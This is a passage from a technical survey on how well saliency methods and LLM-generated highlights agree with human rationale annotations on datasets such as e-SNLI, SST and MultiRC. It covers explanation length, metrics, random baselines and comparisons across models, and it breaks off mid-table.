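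The number of words people highlighted can also hint at the label. In e-SNLI, a highlight that covers 40% of the words suggests entailment. This is harmless if the evaluator uses the number only to decide how many words to keep from a finished ranking, but it could influence the answer if a prompt tells a language model how many words to list. In SST, some highlights cover the whole sentence, as with "I wanted my money back". Every method then marks all five words and scores 1, regardless of how it ranked them.

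A fixed percentage needs no human highlights, so it is practical for new data. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) uses 20% as the standard length for both SST and MultiRC. That is close to human coverage on MultiRC but far below it on SST, where it would limit the best possible F1 to about 0.73. Percentages are also crude for short texts. In "It's just incredibly dull", the 20% rule allows only "incredibly" and leaves out "dull", which expresses the criticism. When Chrysostomou and Aletras raised the limit to 40% and let the length vary, their method marked "incredibly dull".

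The share of text that people mark may not be the right length for readers either. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) tested a model that selects a set share of a film review. People saw only the selection and guessed how the model had classified the review. They were right 61% of the time when they saw 10% of the text, compared with 63% for random words. Accuracy improved with longer selections and began to level off at around 40% of the text. Carton and colleagues report that annotators marked only 11.3% of the text in ERASER's film reviews. Annotators can pick out a few telling phrases because they have read the whole review, but people who see only a machine's selection may need much more.

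The last option is to let the number of selected words depend on the scores. The simplest way is to keep every word whose score passes a threshold. Kamp and colleagues object that scores tend to get smaller as sentences get longer, so a fixed threshold selects too few words from long texts. They propose selecting peaks, which are words that score higher than both their neighbours and above the average for the text. The number of peaks varies between texts and between methods, and nobody has to choose it in advance.

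However, this rule is biased against phrases, because two neighbouring words can't both be peaks. In one e-SNLI premise, people highlighted "holds a stick", but an explanation could mark at most "holds" and "stick". Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture people's habit of grouping words into phrases. The restriction matters even more for MultiRC, where people highlighted whole sentences, so recall could not go much above one half.

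Letting the method choose how many words to mark is the most realistic test, because a user who wants an explanation of a new text has no human highlight to consult. But the score then depends both on whether the method ranks the right words first and on whether it stops at the right place. Average precision, or marking as many words as the human did in each text, is better for comparing rankings. The method's own length is appropriate for judging finished explanations, provided that the evaluator also reports coverage.

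### How much text explanations mark in practice

Few studies report explanation coverage, and the figures for the three datasets come from different models and rules. The human figures in the table below are ranges across different ways of counting. The extractor is the two-part model that learned only from labels, and its coverage is estimated from its precision and recall.

| Dataset | Human coverage | How the explanation got its length | Explanation coverage |
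|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 35–46% | Largest change in output, at most 20% | 16% |
| SST | 35–46% | Largest change in output, at most 40% | 30% |
| e-SNLI | 19–27% | Peaks, Partition SHAP | 21% |
| e-SNLI | 19–27% | Peaks, Integrated Gradients | 35% |
| e-SNLI | 19–27% | Extractor's own selection | About 67% |
| MultiRC | 15–23% | Largest change in output, at most 20% | 15% |
| MultiRC | 15–23% | Largest change in output, at most 40% | 29% |
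| MultiRC | 15–23% | Extractor's own selection | About 23% |

The SST figures and the first two for MultiRC come from Chrysostomou and Aletras, who choose an explanation length for each text. They remove the highest-scoring word, then the top two, and so on up to a limit, recording how much the classifier's output changes each time. On long texts they remove words in steps of 2% to save time. The explanation is the selection whose removal changes the output most.

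The limit is mostly why the resulting lengths look close to human coverage on MultiRC. When the researchers doubled the limit from 20% to 40%, average coverage nearly doubled on both datasets, and in all four cases it was between 73% and 80% of the limit. This is unsurprising, since removing more words usually changes the output more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the classifiers relied on about 15% or 30% of the text.

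The e-SNLI figures for peaks depend less on a chosen limit. Kamp and colleagues applied six scoring methods to DistilBERT, a small language model they had trained on e-SNLI. Partition SHAP, a faster variant of SHAP, averaged 4.5 peaks per pair, and Integrated Gradients averaged 7.3. A pair has about 21 tokens, of which people highlighted about 4. Kamp and colleagues describe these lengths as close to human preferences, which fits Partition SHAP better than Integrated Gradients, whose explanations were almost twice as long as the highlights.

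If every highlight had four words, an explanation with 4.5 words could score at most 0.94 F1, and one with 7.3 words at most 0.71. Partition SHAP would therefore have an advantage from length alone. Part of that advantage would be legitimate if the aim were concise explanations, but it would not be evidence about the rankings.

Kamp and colleagues' own measure of agreement does not penalize length in this way. Each word gets a score equal to the share of methods that selected it, and the measure averages these scores over all the words that at least one method selected. If two methods each select k words and share t of them, the result is

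$$\text{agreement} = \frac{k}{2k - t}$$

This measure is 1 when the selections are identical and 0.5 when they have nothing in common. It also rises with k by chance. For two random selections from 21 words, it is about 0.55 when each has four words and 0.60 when each has seven. Some of the increase that Kamp and colleagues observed at larger k is therefore due to chance.

The comparison of methods is still informative because all the methods used the same cut-off. With short selections, Partition SHAP and LIME matched human highlights better than the gradient-based methods, which needed longer selections to reach similar agreement. When the selection length was set separately for each method by counting peaks, most of this gap disappeared. A study that tests only one cut-off may report a difference between methods that would disappear at another.

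The extractor marked an estimated two thirds of the text on e-SNLI and less than a quarter on MultiRC, even though the type of model was the same and the penalty for selecting words was similar. Carton, Kanoria and Tan had tried three strengths of the penalty and kept the version that selected the least text while remaining reasonably accurate. Even so, its selections on e-SNLI were more than twice as long as the human highlights. On MultiRC its selections were closer in length to the human highlights, but its F1 was only 0.22. A random selection of the same length would have scored about 0.19, and marking the whole passage would have scored about 0.27.

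### Measuring concentration without a cut-off

Explanation coverage is defined only after someone has used the scores to select words. Without a selection, one can still measure how concentrated the scores are on a few words. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the toolkit of that name, uses Shannon entropy and the Gini index for this.

Both start from each word's share of the total score. If p_i is the share of word i, ignoring signs, the entropy is

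$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

It is 0 when one word has the whole score and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n words have equal scores. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, works in the opposite direction. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$G = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\, p_i$$

It is 0 when all words have equal scores and close to 1 when a single word has everything.

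Entropy and the Gini index are most clearly linked to coverage when k of the n words have equal scores and the rest have zero. The entropy H is then ln k, so e^H equals k, and the Gini index is 1 − k/n, or 1 − c. For example, if an explanation divides its score equally between "sits" and "laying", it covers 2 words in 24, its entropy is 0.69 and its Gini index is 0.92.

The two measures can disagree when scores are uneven. Suppose "laying" has half of the total score and the other 23 words share the rest equally. The entropy of these scores matches that of an equal split among 9.6 words, or 40% of the text, while their Gini index matches that of an equal split among 54% of the text. Both figures are correct, but neither gives the number of words that mattered.

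Both measures also depend on the scale of the scores. Squaring every score leaves the ranking and average precision unchanged but makes the explanation look more concentrated. A difference in the Gini index between two methods may therefore come from how they calculate scores. Neither measure takes into account which words have the high scores, so an explanation can be highly concentrated on words that nobody would highlight.

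Dhaini and colleagues' results on film reviews show that an explanation's concentration can have little to do with its agreement with human highlights. Of the eight methods they tested on one classifier, Integrated Gradients had the highest Gini index, 0.51, and a version of SHAP that accounts for interactions between words had the lowest, 0.29, yet their token F1 scores were almost identical, at 0.294 and 0.296. The toolkit cuts rankings at a common length before it calculates F1, so how steeply the values fall doesn't affect the score.

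The entropy values in the same comparison are all around 0.012. Scores spread over several hundred tokens would normally have an entropy of 5 or 6, so the toolkit presumably divides by the number of tokens. The published values are therefore usable for ranking the methods on the same texts, but they aren't comparable with entropies from other software.

### Coverage of reasons instead of words

*LITEX* uses "coverage" differently, to mean how much of the range of human explanations a language model's written explanations include. Highlights can't show this range. In one e-SNLI pair, two annotators both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one explained that people do not usually wear them together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

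The study had three language models write several explanations for each e-SNLI pair in its sample. The researchers converted every explanation, human or generated, into a point on a two-dimensional map, where explanations with similar meanings should be close together. They drew the smallest convex shape around each model's points. A pair counted as fully covered if all the human points were inside the shape, and as partially covered if at least one was.

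They compared three kinds of prompt. The first gave only the two sentences and the label. In the second, the model also had to predict which words people would highlight and use them to explain the label. The third described eight types of reasoning, such as relying on a difference in meaning or on everyday knowledge, with an example of each. The table gives the share of pairs with full coverage, then the share with partial coverage.

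| Model | Label only | Guided by highlights | Guided by types of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% / 21.6% | 1.1% / 13.5% | 10.7% / 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 4.0% / 20.5% | 2.3% / 14.9% | 17.8% / 61.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.7% / 15.4% | 0.5% / 8.2% | 16.7% / 65.2% |

All three models did worse with highlights as guidance than with no guidance, while the list of reasoning types helped a great deal. This may be because choosing words first narrows what the model writes about, whereas the list prompts it to consider different arguments. The models predicted these highlights themselves, so the figures do not measure how much human highlights would help.

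More varied explanations can also score higher on this measure, whether or not they are good. A few unusual explanations can stretch the shape until it encloses the human ones, much as marking more words raises recall. The study therefore also reports the share of the shape's area that overlaps with the area spanned by the human explanations. For GPT-4o, this share was 5.7% with the label alone and 5.6% with the types of reasoning, even though the second prompt's explanations covered far more of the human ones.

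## How well saliency methods agree with human highlights

Saliency methods usually agree with human highlights better than random rankings do, but some barely beat the random score while others double or triple it. Studies use different metrics and different versions of the highlights, so margins over a random baseline are safer to compare than raw scores, although not every study reports a baseline. Most of the results below come from e-SNLI and from small classifiers trained for the task.

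### Premise against hypothesis

In *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, Thorne et al. (2019) scored the two sentences of each e-SNLI pair separately. Their classifier used an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, and got about 81% of the labels right. They explained its answers with LIME, attention weights above a threshold, and Anchors, which searches for a small set of words that keeps the answer the same when other words change.

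They also trained a version of the classifier with penalties that made its attention more selective. The penalties discouraged evenly spread weights and pushed at least one weight up and at least one down in each sentence. For neutral pairs, the penalties also pushed the premise weights down, in line with e-SNLI's rule against highlighting premise words.

Annotators highlighted 18.5% of the premise words and 35.2% of the hypothesis words in the test pairs, counting every word that at least one of them marked. These shares and the published precision and recall are enough to estimate how much text each method marked and what a random selection of that size would score.

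| | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Estimated coverage | Random F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise** | | | | | |
| Attention | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 18% | 0.18 |
| Attention with penalties | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 25% | 0.21 |
| Anchors | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 9% | 0.12 |
| LIME | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 15% | 0.16 |
| **Hypothesis** | | | | | |
| Attention | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 26% | 0.30 |
| Attention with penalties | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 42% | 0.38 |
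| Anchors | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 42% | 0.38 |
| LIME | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 41% | 0.38 |

LIME had the highest F1 on both the premise and the hypothesis. Its F1 was higher on the hypothesis, but people highlight about twice as large a share of the hypothesis as of the premise, which makes a high F1 easier to get. LIME beat chance by more on the premise, where it scored more than three times as high as a random selection. Marking every word would beat plain attention on both sentences, with an F1 of 0.31 on the premise and 0.52 on the hypothesis.

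Attention weights matched human highlights in the premise no better than chance. Thorne and colleagues point out that their classifier encodes the premise and hypothesis independently, although the label depends on comparing words across them. But LIME, applied to the same classifier, often picked premise words that people had highlighted. The classifier's output evidently depended on such words, even though the attention weights did not show it.

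The penalties helped only on the hypothesis. Part of that gain came from marking more words, but precision also rose. The researchers chose the settings of their attention models partly by hypothesis F1 on development pairs, while LIME and Anchors ran with default or recommended settings. This favored attention on the hypothesis, but LIME still did better. LIME took 64 seconds per pair on one processor thread, compared with 0.01 seconds for attention.

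### Short pairs against long passages

DeYoung and colleagues tested attention, gradients and LIME on e-SNLI and MultiRC. Their classifier passed the text through BERT, then an LSTM, then an attention layer. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, with the margin over random scores in brackets.

| | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.395 (+0.038) | 0.244 (+0.058) |
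| Gradient | 0.416 (+0.059) | 0.224 (+0.038) |
| LIME | 0.513 (+0.156) | 0.208 (+0.022) |
| Random | 0.357 | 0.186 |

The order of the three methods reverses. LIME is clearly best on e-SNLI and worst on MultiRC, where it hardly beats random scores.

One likely reason is that people highlighted whole sentences in MultiRC. The LSTM mixes information from neighboring words before the attention layer weighs them, so neighbors may get similar weights, which suits sentence-length highlights. LIME estimates a separate coefficient for each word, and a MultiRC input has about 300 words, many more than an e-SNLI pair. The classifier was also much weaker on MultiRC, with a macro F1 of 0.655 against 0.960 on e-SNLI, so there may have been less good evidence for any method to find. DeYoung and colleagues did not test these explanations. The MultiRC test items come from only 83 passages, so a gap of 0.02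 between two methods may not mean much.

DeYoung and colleagues conclude that attention agrees better with human highlights overall, and it has the highest score on five of their seven datasets. But two of those five results look suspicious. Attention scored 0.506 on reports of clinical trials, compared with 0.014 for random scores, and 0.525 on yes/no questions about Wikipedia, compared with 0.074. Gradients and LIME were at chance on both datasets.

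Tied scores could explain this. The documents have thousands of words, so many attention weights may have been too small to tell apart. When every word has the same score and the evaluator joins the curve's points with straight lines, the area is (1 + h)/2, where h is human coverage. Using the random scores as estimates of h gives areas of 0.507 and 0.537. On the trial reports, deleting the words with the most attention changed the classifier's output no more than deleting random words. Without these two datasets, the evidence for attention comes only from MultiRC, film reviews and a set of commonsense questions where attention beat random scores by only 0.012.

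### Gradients against methods that change the input

Atanasova and colleagues found that a different method scored highest on e-SNLI. They trained five copies each of BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which processes short runs of words, and averaged each model's results. Besides LIME and gradient methods, they tested sampled Shapley values and occlusion, which blanks out one word at a time and measures how the output changes. Zaman and Belinkov later ran a similar test on three BERT classifiers. The scores are mean average precision (MAP).

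| | BERT | CNN | LSTM | BERT, Zaman and Belinkov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient, L2 norm | 0.624 | 0.580 | 0.511 | 0.651 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.615 | 0.600 | 0.502 | 0.653 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.487 | 0.358 | 0.547 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 0.471 | 0.396 | 0.522 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.466 | 0.429 | 0.407 |
| Input×Gradient, average | 0.356 | 0.435 | 0.364 | 0.395 |
| Random | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.297 | – |

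The two BERT columns agree closely. In both, gradients combined with the L2 norm score highest, followed by occlusion, Shapley sampling and LIME. Zaman and Belinkov's figures are for explanations of the classifier's predicted label. When they explained its loss on the correct label instead, occlusion fell to 0.476 and Shapley sampling to 0.460, but the order stayed the same.

Both studies also tested Guided Backpropagation, which changes how gradients pass through ReLU functions. Its L2 scores on BERT are identical to those of the plain gradient, as expected, because BERT uses a different function in place of ReLU. The match therefore isn't separate evidence in favor of gradients.

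LIME beat the gradient in ERASER but lost to it on BERT in Atanasova and colleagues' study. LIME's margin over random was similar in the two studies, at 0.156 in ERASER and 0.168 in Atanasova and colleagues' study, but the gradient's margin rose from 0.059 to 0.318. A different way of combining the gradient values for each word could account for a gap of that size. When Atanasova and colleagues averaged the Input×Gradient values instead of taking the L2 norm, the margin on BERT was also 0.059. This is only a likely explanation, because the studies also used different metrics and classifiers. Even so, it is worth checking how a study combined the gradient values before relying on its comparison of LIME with gradients.

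More accurate classifiers did not always produce explanations closer to human highlights. BERT had both the highest F1 on the task (0.892) and the highest agreement. But the LSTM classified slightly better than the CNN (0.793 against 0.768), and every saliency method except averaged Guided Backpropagation agreed less with human highlights on the LSTM than on the CNN. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's internal representations may be less aligned with human reasons.

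The lead of the L2 gradients is less certain outside e-SNLI. Atanasova and colleagues' sentiment data were tweets and long film reviews, not SST. On tweets, Input×Gradient scored 0.774 on BERT, LIME 0.745 and the plain gradient 0.726. A random ranking scored 0.573, because people had highlighted about half of each tweet. On film reviews, random rankings scored 0.079. Input×Gradient scored highest on BERT, at 0.193, but LIME scored highest on the CNN, at 0.125. The researchers left out datasets with sentence-level highlights, such as MultiRC, because they thought these would require other types of model.

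### Highlights in other languages

Zaman and Belinkov also published highlights for inference pairs in 15 languages, but generated them automatically instead of collecting them from people. They scored the words of the English pairs with the L2 gradient of a multilingual BERT, selected the words above a threshold, and used word alignment to transfer the selection to translations of the same pairs.

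They then applied the same gradient method to each translation and measured how well its output matched the transferred highlights. MAP ranged from 0.543 for Chinese to 0.932 for Thai, and was 1 for English, where the method was scored against its own output. These figures measure the method's consistency across translations, not its agreement with people.

Zaman and Belinkov had annotators correct the automatic highlights for 30 pairs in each of four languages. Token F1 between the original and corrected highlights was 0.68 for Arabic, 0.74 for Turkish, 0.79 for English and 0.85 for Russian. Correcting a highlight is easier than choosing one, and an annotator may leave a debatable word alone. The English score is higher than the 0.67 or so that two independent e-SNLI annotators would probably reach, which suggests that the automatic highlights influenced the annotators.

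### Agreement without a trained classifier

Atanasova and colleagues included a second baseline that few other studies use. They computed explanations for classifiers with random weights. If explanations agree with human highlights because of what a trained classifier has learned, that agreement should disappear when the weights are random.

On BERT, the L2 gradient's agreement with human highlights fell from 0.615 on trained classifiers to 0.255 on untrained ones, slightly below a random ranking. On the CNN it fell from 0.600 to 0.339. On the LSTM it fell only from 0.502 to 0.410, so most of the margin over a random ranking remained without training. The gradient of an untrained LSTM even matched human highlights better than Shapley sampling (0.396) or occlusion (0.358) did on a trained one.

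Word position may be part of the reason. Suppose a ranking puts all the hypothesis words first, in random order, and then all the premise words. With typical sentence lengths and the highlighting shares from Thorne and colleagues, its expected average precision is about 0.42, compared with 0.34 for a completely random ranking. An untrained network that processes the hypothesis last could easily have larger gradients there. This is a guess about the LSTM, but the advantage of ranking hypothesis words first affects any study that scores both sentences together. Evaluators can avoid it by scoring the sentences separately or by adding a hypothesis-first baseline.

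A simple word heuristic can also agree with people without running a classifier. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2021), in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, scored each word by its similarity to the words in the other sentence:

$$\text{score}(w_i) = \text{rescale}\Big(\sum_{j} \cos(w_i, v_j)\Big)$$

Here w_i is the vector of a word in one sentence, and the v_j are the vectors of the words in the other sentence, excluding stop words such as "the". The rescaling puts the scores between 0 and 1. They compared the heuristic with the attention weights of an LSTM classifier on roughly 3,000 entailment pairs from e-SNLI.

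The heuristic matched the human highlights better than attention did. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.52 with the highlights overall, though agreement varied widely from pair to pair. Attention went mostly to determiners, punctuation and other words that people rarely highlight. The researchers also reversed the test by treating the heuristic's top words as the standard. With a cut-off of 0.5, the human highlights had an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 and attention had 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. (The ROC curve plots the share of correct words found against the share of other words wrongly marked.)

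The heuristic's success is a little surprising, because a repeated word is maximally similar to its copy and e-SNLI's workers were told to skip repeated words. Much of the agreement may come from favoring content words, since verbs, nouns and adjectives make up about 73% of the highlighted words in the test pairs. A saliency method should therefore beat a content-word baseline as well as a random one before its score is taken as a sign that it found the reasons for a label. The study dates from 2021 and uses an LSTM classifier, so the result is weak evidence about attention in newer models.

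### Single words, word pairs and phrase pairs

Explanations that score pairs of words suit natural-language inference because the label depends on how the two sentences relate. For the premise "A man playing guitar on stage" and the hypothesis "A man playing banjo on the floor", scores for single words can mark "guitar", "banjo", "stage" and "floor", but they can't show that the classifier compared "guitar" with "banjo", as scores for pairs can.

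In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein compared explanations made of single words, word pairs and phrase pairs on 3,865 SNLI sentence pairs. They scored single words with Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients, and scored word pairs with a technique related to each. To get phrase pairs, they treated the words as a network linked by the word-pair scores and used an algorithm to find groups of strongly linked words. Neighboring words in a group form a phrase, and they scored each phrase pair by averaging the scores of the word pairs inside it.

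Phrase pairs contain many more words than the same number of single words, so the researchers counted the distinct words in each input's top phrase pairs and took single words or word pairs from the other rankings until they had equally many. The human standard came from SpanEx, whose annotators had linked phrases across the two sentences. The table shows MAP for the words alone, ignoring the links between them.

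| | Shapley | Attention | Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | | | | |
| Single words | 0.755 | 0.776 | 0.707 | 0.763 |
| Word pairs | 0.749 | 0.796 | 0.732 | 0.750 |
| Phrase pairs | 0.756 | 0.783 | 0.765 | 0.770 |
| **BART** | | | | |
| Single words | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.704 | 0.733 |
| Word pairs | 0.849 | 0.759 | 0.861 | 0.753 |
| Phrase pairs | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.828 | 0.700 |

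Random selections already score between 0.70 and 0.77, so these scores are less impressive than they look beside those for e-SNLI. The task is probably easy because the standard includes every word in any annotated link, and SpanEx automatically adds links between matching words. Single words score below the random baseline in four of the six cases.

Word pairs agreed with human highlights much better than single words did on BART, where pairs from the Shapley method scored 0.849 and single words scored 0.657. Random pairs and random single words scored about the same as each other, so the pair format alone doesn't explain the gap. On BERT the differences were small, and with Shapley values pairs did slightly worse than single words.

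Shapley sampling on BERT, which scores single words, got 0.511 on e-SNLI, well above the 0.297 of a random ranking. The e-SNLI highlights mostly leave out words that appear in both sentences, while SpanEx includes them, so a method that concentrates on the words that differ will tend to do well on e-SNLI and lose credit on SpanEx. A method can therefore agree poorly with one set of highlights and well with another, even for the same task and similar models.

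Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein also tested whether the explanations linked the right words or phrases:

| | Shapley | Attention | Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word pairs | 0.290 | 0.370 | 0.351 | 0.234 |
| BERT, phrase pairs | 0.302 | 0.574 | 0.394 | 0.338 |
| BART, word pairs | 0.324 | 0.352 | 0.331 | 0.138 |
| BART, phrase pairs | 0.374 | 0.473 | 0.342 | 0.283 |

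Scores are much lower on this harder test, but the margins over random are mostly larger, so the test is more informative. Attention gives the best links on both models, even though attention scores for single words barely beat chance on the same data. Attention weights directly link pairs of words, and giving each word only one score loses that information. The Shapley version is the weakest for phrase pairs on BERT and scores below random, so choosing phrase pairs does not guarantee good agreement.

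### Larger models

In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) tested whether agreement with human highlights improves with model size. They applied LIME to four DeBERTaV3 classifiers with 22 million to 304 million parameters, using 100 e-SNLI pairs. They kept as many of LIME's top-ranked words as people highlight on average, then measured the intersection over union (IOU) with the human highlights.

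Accuracy rose from 92.0% for the smallest model to 93.2% for the largest, but IOU did not rise. From the smallest model to the largest, it was 0.282, 0.259, 0.254 and 0.256, each with a standard error of about 0.017, so the small decline could be due to chance. The study has no random baseline, but people highlighted about 19% of the words, and a random selection of that size would have an IOU of roughly 0.10.

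The experiment suggests that making the model 14 times larger had no big effect on how well LIME's explanations agree with human highlights, at least on this small sample. Heyen and colleagues take the flat scores as a sign that the explanations don't match the models' internal processes, but the scores could be flat for other reasons. Accuracy on e-SNLI improved by only about one point, so the models may have used much the same words. A larger model could also become more accurate by using words that people don't highlight, and then a correct explanation would not agree with people any better.

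Even the largest of these classifiers is tiny by 2026 standards, and BERT is smaller, with 110 million parameters. The scores for attention, gradients and LIME therefore provide little evidence about current systems. They are still useful for choosing baselines and showing how much a score depends on the setup.

This kind of test is still used. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) scores Integrated Gradients and SHAP against human highlights to compare agreement across demographic groups. Research on larger models has put more weight on faithfulness. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) tests saliency methods on text-generating models as large as Llama-3.1-70B and measures their alignment on a curated dataset. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026)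 includes SST sentences and a Llama model, but it uses a few well-chosen examples to illustrate the match with sentiment words. In a positive review, for instance, its method Grad-ELLM selects "engrossing" and "never boring". These examples don't show how often the method finds such phrases.

The computation required is one obstacle to repeating the full comparisons on large models. In Atanasova and colleagues' tests on BERT, Shapley sampling needed about 330 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Heyen and colleagues used only 100 pairs because LIME required so much computation, and Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein left out larger text-generating models because they lacked the computing resources. Gradients need much less computation, but they require access to the model's internals, and companies do not usually give outside researchers that access to their strongest models.

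## Highlights that language models extract from their own input

A language model that follows instructions can list words as the reasons for its answer, which a trained classifier cannot do. A researcher can therefore get a highlight either by asking the model for these words, which gives a self-extracted highlight, or by computing saliency scores for the word it gives as its answer. Studies disagree about which kind of highlight is closer to human highlights and which is more faithful.

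### Asking for words and scoring the answer

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on 300 test pairs from e-SNLI. One pair has the premise "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and the hypothesis "There are ten children playing". The label is contradiction, and human annotators highlighted "five" and "ten".

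For the self-extracted highlights, the model was given both sentences and the label, and asked for the words most relevant to understanding how the sentences relate. For the saliency scores, the label was added to the end of a classification prompt, as if the model had answered. Each earlier word's contribution to the label was then computed with attention weights, plain gradients and Input×Gradient, and the highest-scoring words were kept.

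Researchers can ask any language model to list highlights, but they need access to a model's internals to compute saliency scores. However, the list may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, because a model can write a sensible list by reading the two sentences as an annotator would. The e-SNLI prompt encourages this because it supplies the label and does not mention the model's own decision.

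### Finding the listed words in the text

To turn a list of words into a highlight, an evaluator must locate the words in the text. GPT-4 Turbo listed "children" and "ten" for the pair above, but "children" occurs in both sentences. Token F1 is 0.5 if the evaluator marks one copy and 0.4 if the evaluator marks both. Repeated words are common in e-SNLI because the two sentences often describe the same scene.

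*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) describes three ways for a model to point to part of its input. The model can copy the whole text with tags around the chosen parts, give their positions as numbers, or write out only the chosen parts for a program to find. Fayyaz et al. and Brandl and Eberle both rely on a program to find the words.

Models tend to correct text as they copy it, which causes errors. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, changed "Saint - Gaudens" to "Saint-Gaudens", so an exact search would find nothing. Highlighted words that the search misses lower recall, and they stay in the text during a test that should delete them. When a word is repeated, it helps to ask the model which occurrence it is highlighting. On an artificial task full of repeated phrases, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's F1 from 0.485 to 0.865. Asking for character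 positions instead of words worked badly because models cannot count characters reliably.

*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) avoids these problems by allowing the model, at each step, to write only text that continues the original or forms a valid tag, so every tag has an exact position. This failed in 0.022% of about 255,000 outputs, whereas a prompting method without the restriction lost 8.5% of its spans. The models still often tagged the wrong spans. The method also needs control over the model's output probabilities at every step, which companies do not usually give to outside users.

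### Agreement on e-SNLI

Fayyaz and colleagues asked for each list twice, once with no limit on the number of words and once with the number people had highlighted in that pair. They also fine-tuned the three open models on 5,000 labeled pairs, without showing them any highlights. The table gives token F1, for which a random selection with the human word count scores 0.265.

| | Listed, free length | Listed, count given | Gradient | Input×Gradient |
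|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.386 | 0.457 | 0.349 | 0.354 |
| – fine-tuned | 0.384 | 0.443 | 0.466 | 0.464 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.377 | 0.431 | 0.414 | 0.446 |
| – fine-tuned | 0.281 | 0.300 | 0.446 | 0.492 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.364 | 0.401 | 0.465 | 0.405 |
| – fine-tuned | 0.330 | 0.353 | 0.497 | 0.427 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.431 | 0.461 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.514 | 0.525 | – | – |

GPT-4 Turbo's lists match human highlights most closely, but their agreement is below the roughly 0.67 that two annotators would probably reach with each other.

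The study does not report explanation coverage, so the free-length scores do not show how selective the lists were. Marking every word would score roughly 0.42, higher than any of the three open models.

Models can highlight far too much text when no limit is set. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) tests a model on highlighting the passages of Wikipedia articles that are relevant to a query. The model highlighted more than half of the article in about 81% of cases on one test collection and 70% on another, which inflates recall.

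Stating the word count is a form of length matching, so the random baseline equals human coverage. Every model scored higher with the count, but GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.011, so the length of its lists had probably lowered its score by little. The count cannot reveal the label here, because the prompt already includes the label.

All of these highlights are for the correct label, whatever the model predicted. Before fine-tuning, the three open models classified only 31% to 38% of the pairs correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, and Llama-2 and Llama-3 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the pairs. Most of the gradient scores from before fine-tuning therefore explain an answer that the model did not give.

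This problem affects the lists less, because a model may find evidence for a label that it would not have chosen. e-SNLI's annotators similarly justified labels supplied by someone else. Agreement between the lists and the annotators' highlights therefore measures how well a model performs the annotators' task. But the prompt leaves out the annotators' special rules, such as highlighting only hypothesis words on neutral pairs.

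Fine-tuning raised the agreement of gradient-based explanations with human highlights for all three models, but lowered it for the lists the models wrote. Mistral's gradient score rose from 0.465 to 0.497, while its list score with the count given fell from 0.401 to 0.353. Llama-3's list score fell almost to the random score. This is probably because gradients explain the classification, which had improved, while writing a list is a separate task. Training a model to reply with a single label may make it worse at following other instructions.

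Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attributions usually agree better with people than lists do, but they found the opposite on short medical biographies, where the task is to identify the person's occupation. The three open models classified 83% to 90% of the biographies correctly without fine-tuning, and for each model, lists with the count given agreed better with people than any attribution method did. Llama-3 scored 0.600 with lists and 0.456 with Input×Gradient. The advantage of attributions on e-SNLI may therefore depend on the task and on fine-tuning.

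### Sentiment and longer texts

Brandl and Eberle tested Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B without fine-tuning. They had each model classify a text and asked for a highlight only if the answer was correct. For sentiment, the prompt asked for individual words that showed evidence for the label and capped their number.

On the two English sets of SST sentences, Cohen's kappa between the models and people was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Most results for the Danish and Italian translations were in the same range, but Mistral scored 0.32 on Danish and 0.31 on Italian, and Gemma scored 0.33 on Danish.

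These values can be compared roughly with the F1 scores for e-SNLI. If an explanation marks as many words as people did, and h is human coverage, then

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{F1} - h}{1 - h}$$

By this formula, GPT-4 Turbo's 0.525 on e-SNLI corresponds to a kappa of about 0.35, and Llama-3's 0.431 to about 0.23. Small models therefore agreed more closely with people on SST than GPT-4 Turbo did on e-SNLI. Film reviews often contain obvious sentiment words, such as "funny" or "dull", while e-SNLI's annotators followed rules that the models did not know. Brandl and Eberle also point out that the models probably saw SST during training, and may have seen the highlights too.

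Agreement was lower on longer texts. These were news articles that annotators had checked for signs of forced labor, and claims about climate change with five statements from Wikipedia as evidence.

| Task | Average length in tokens | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
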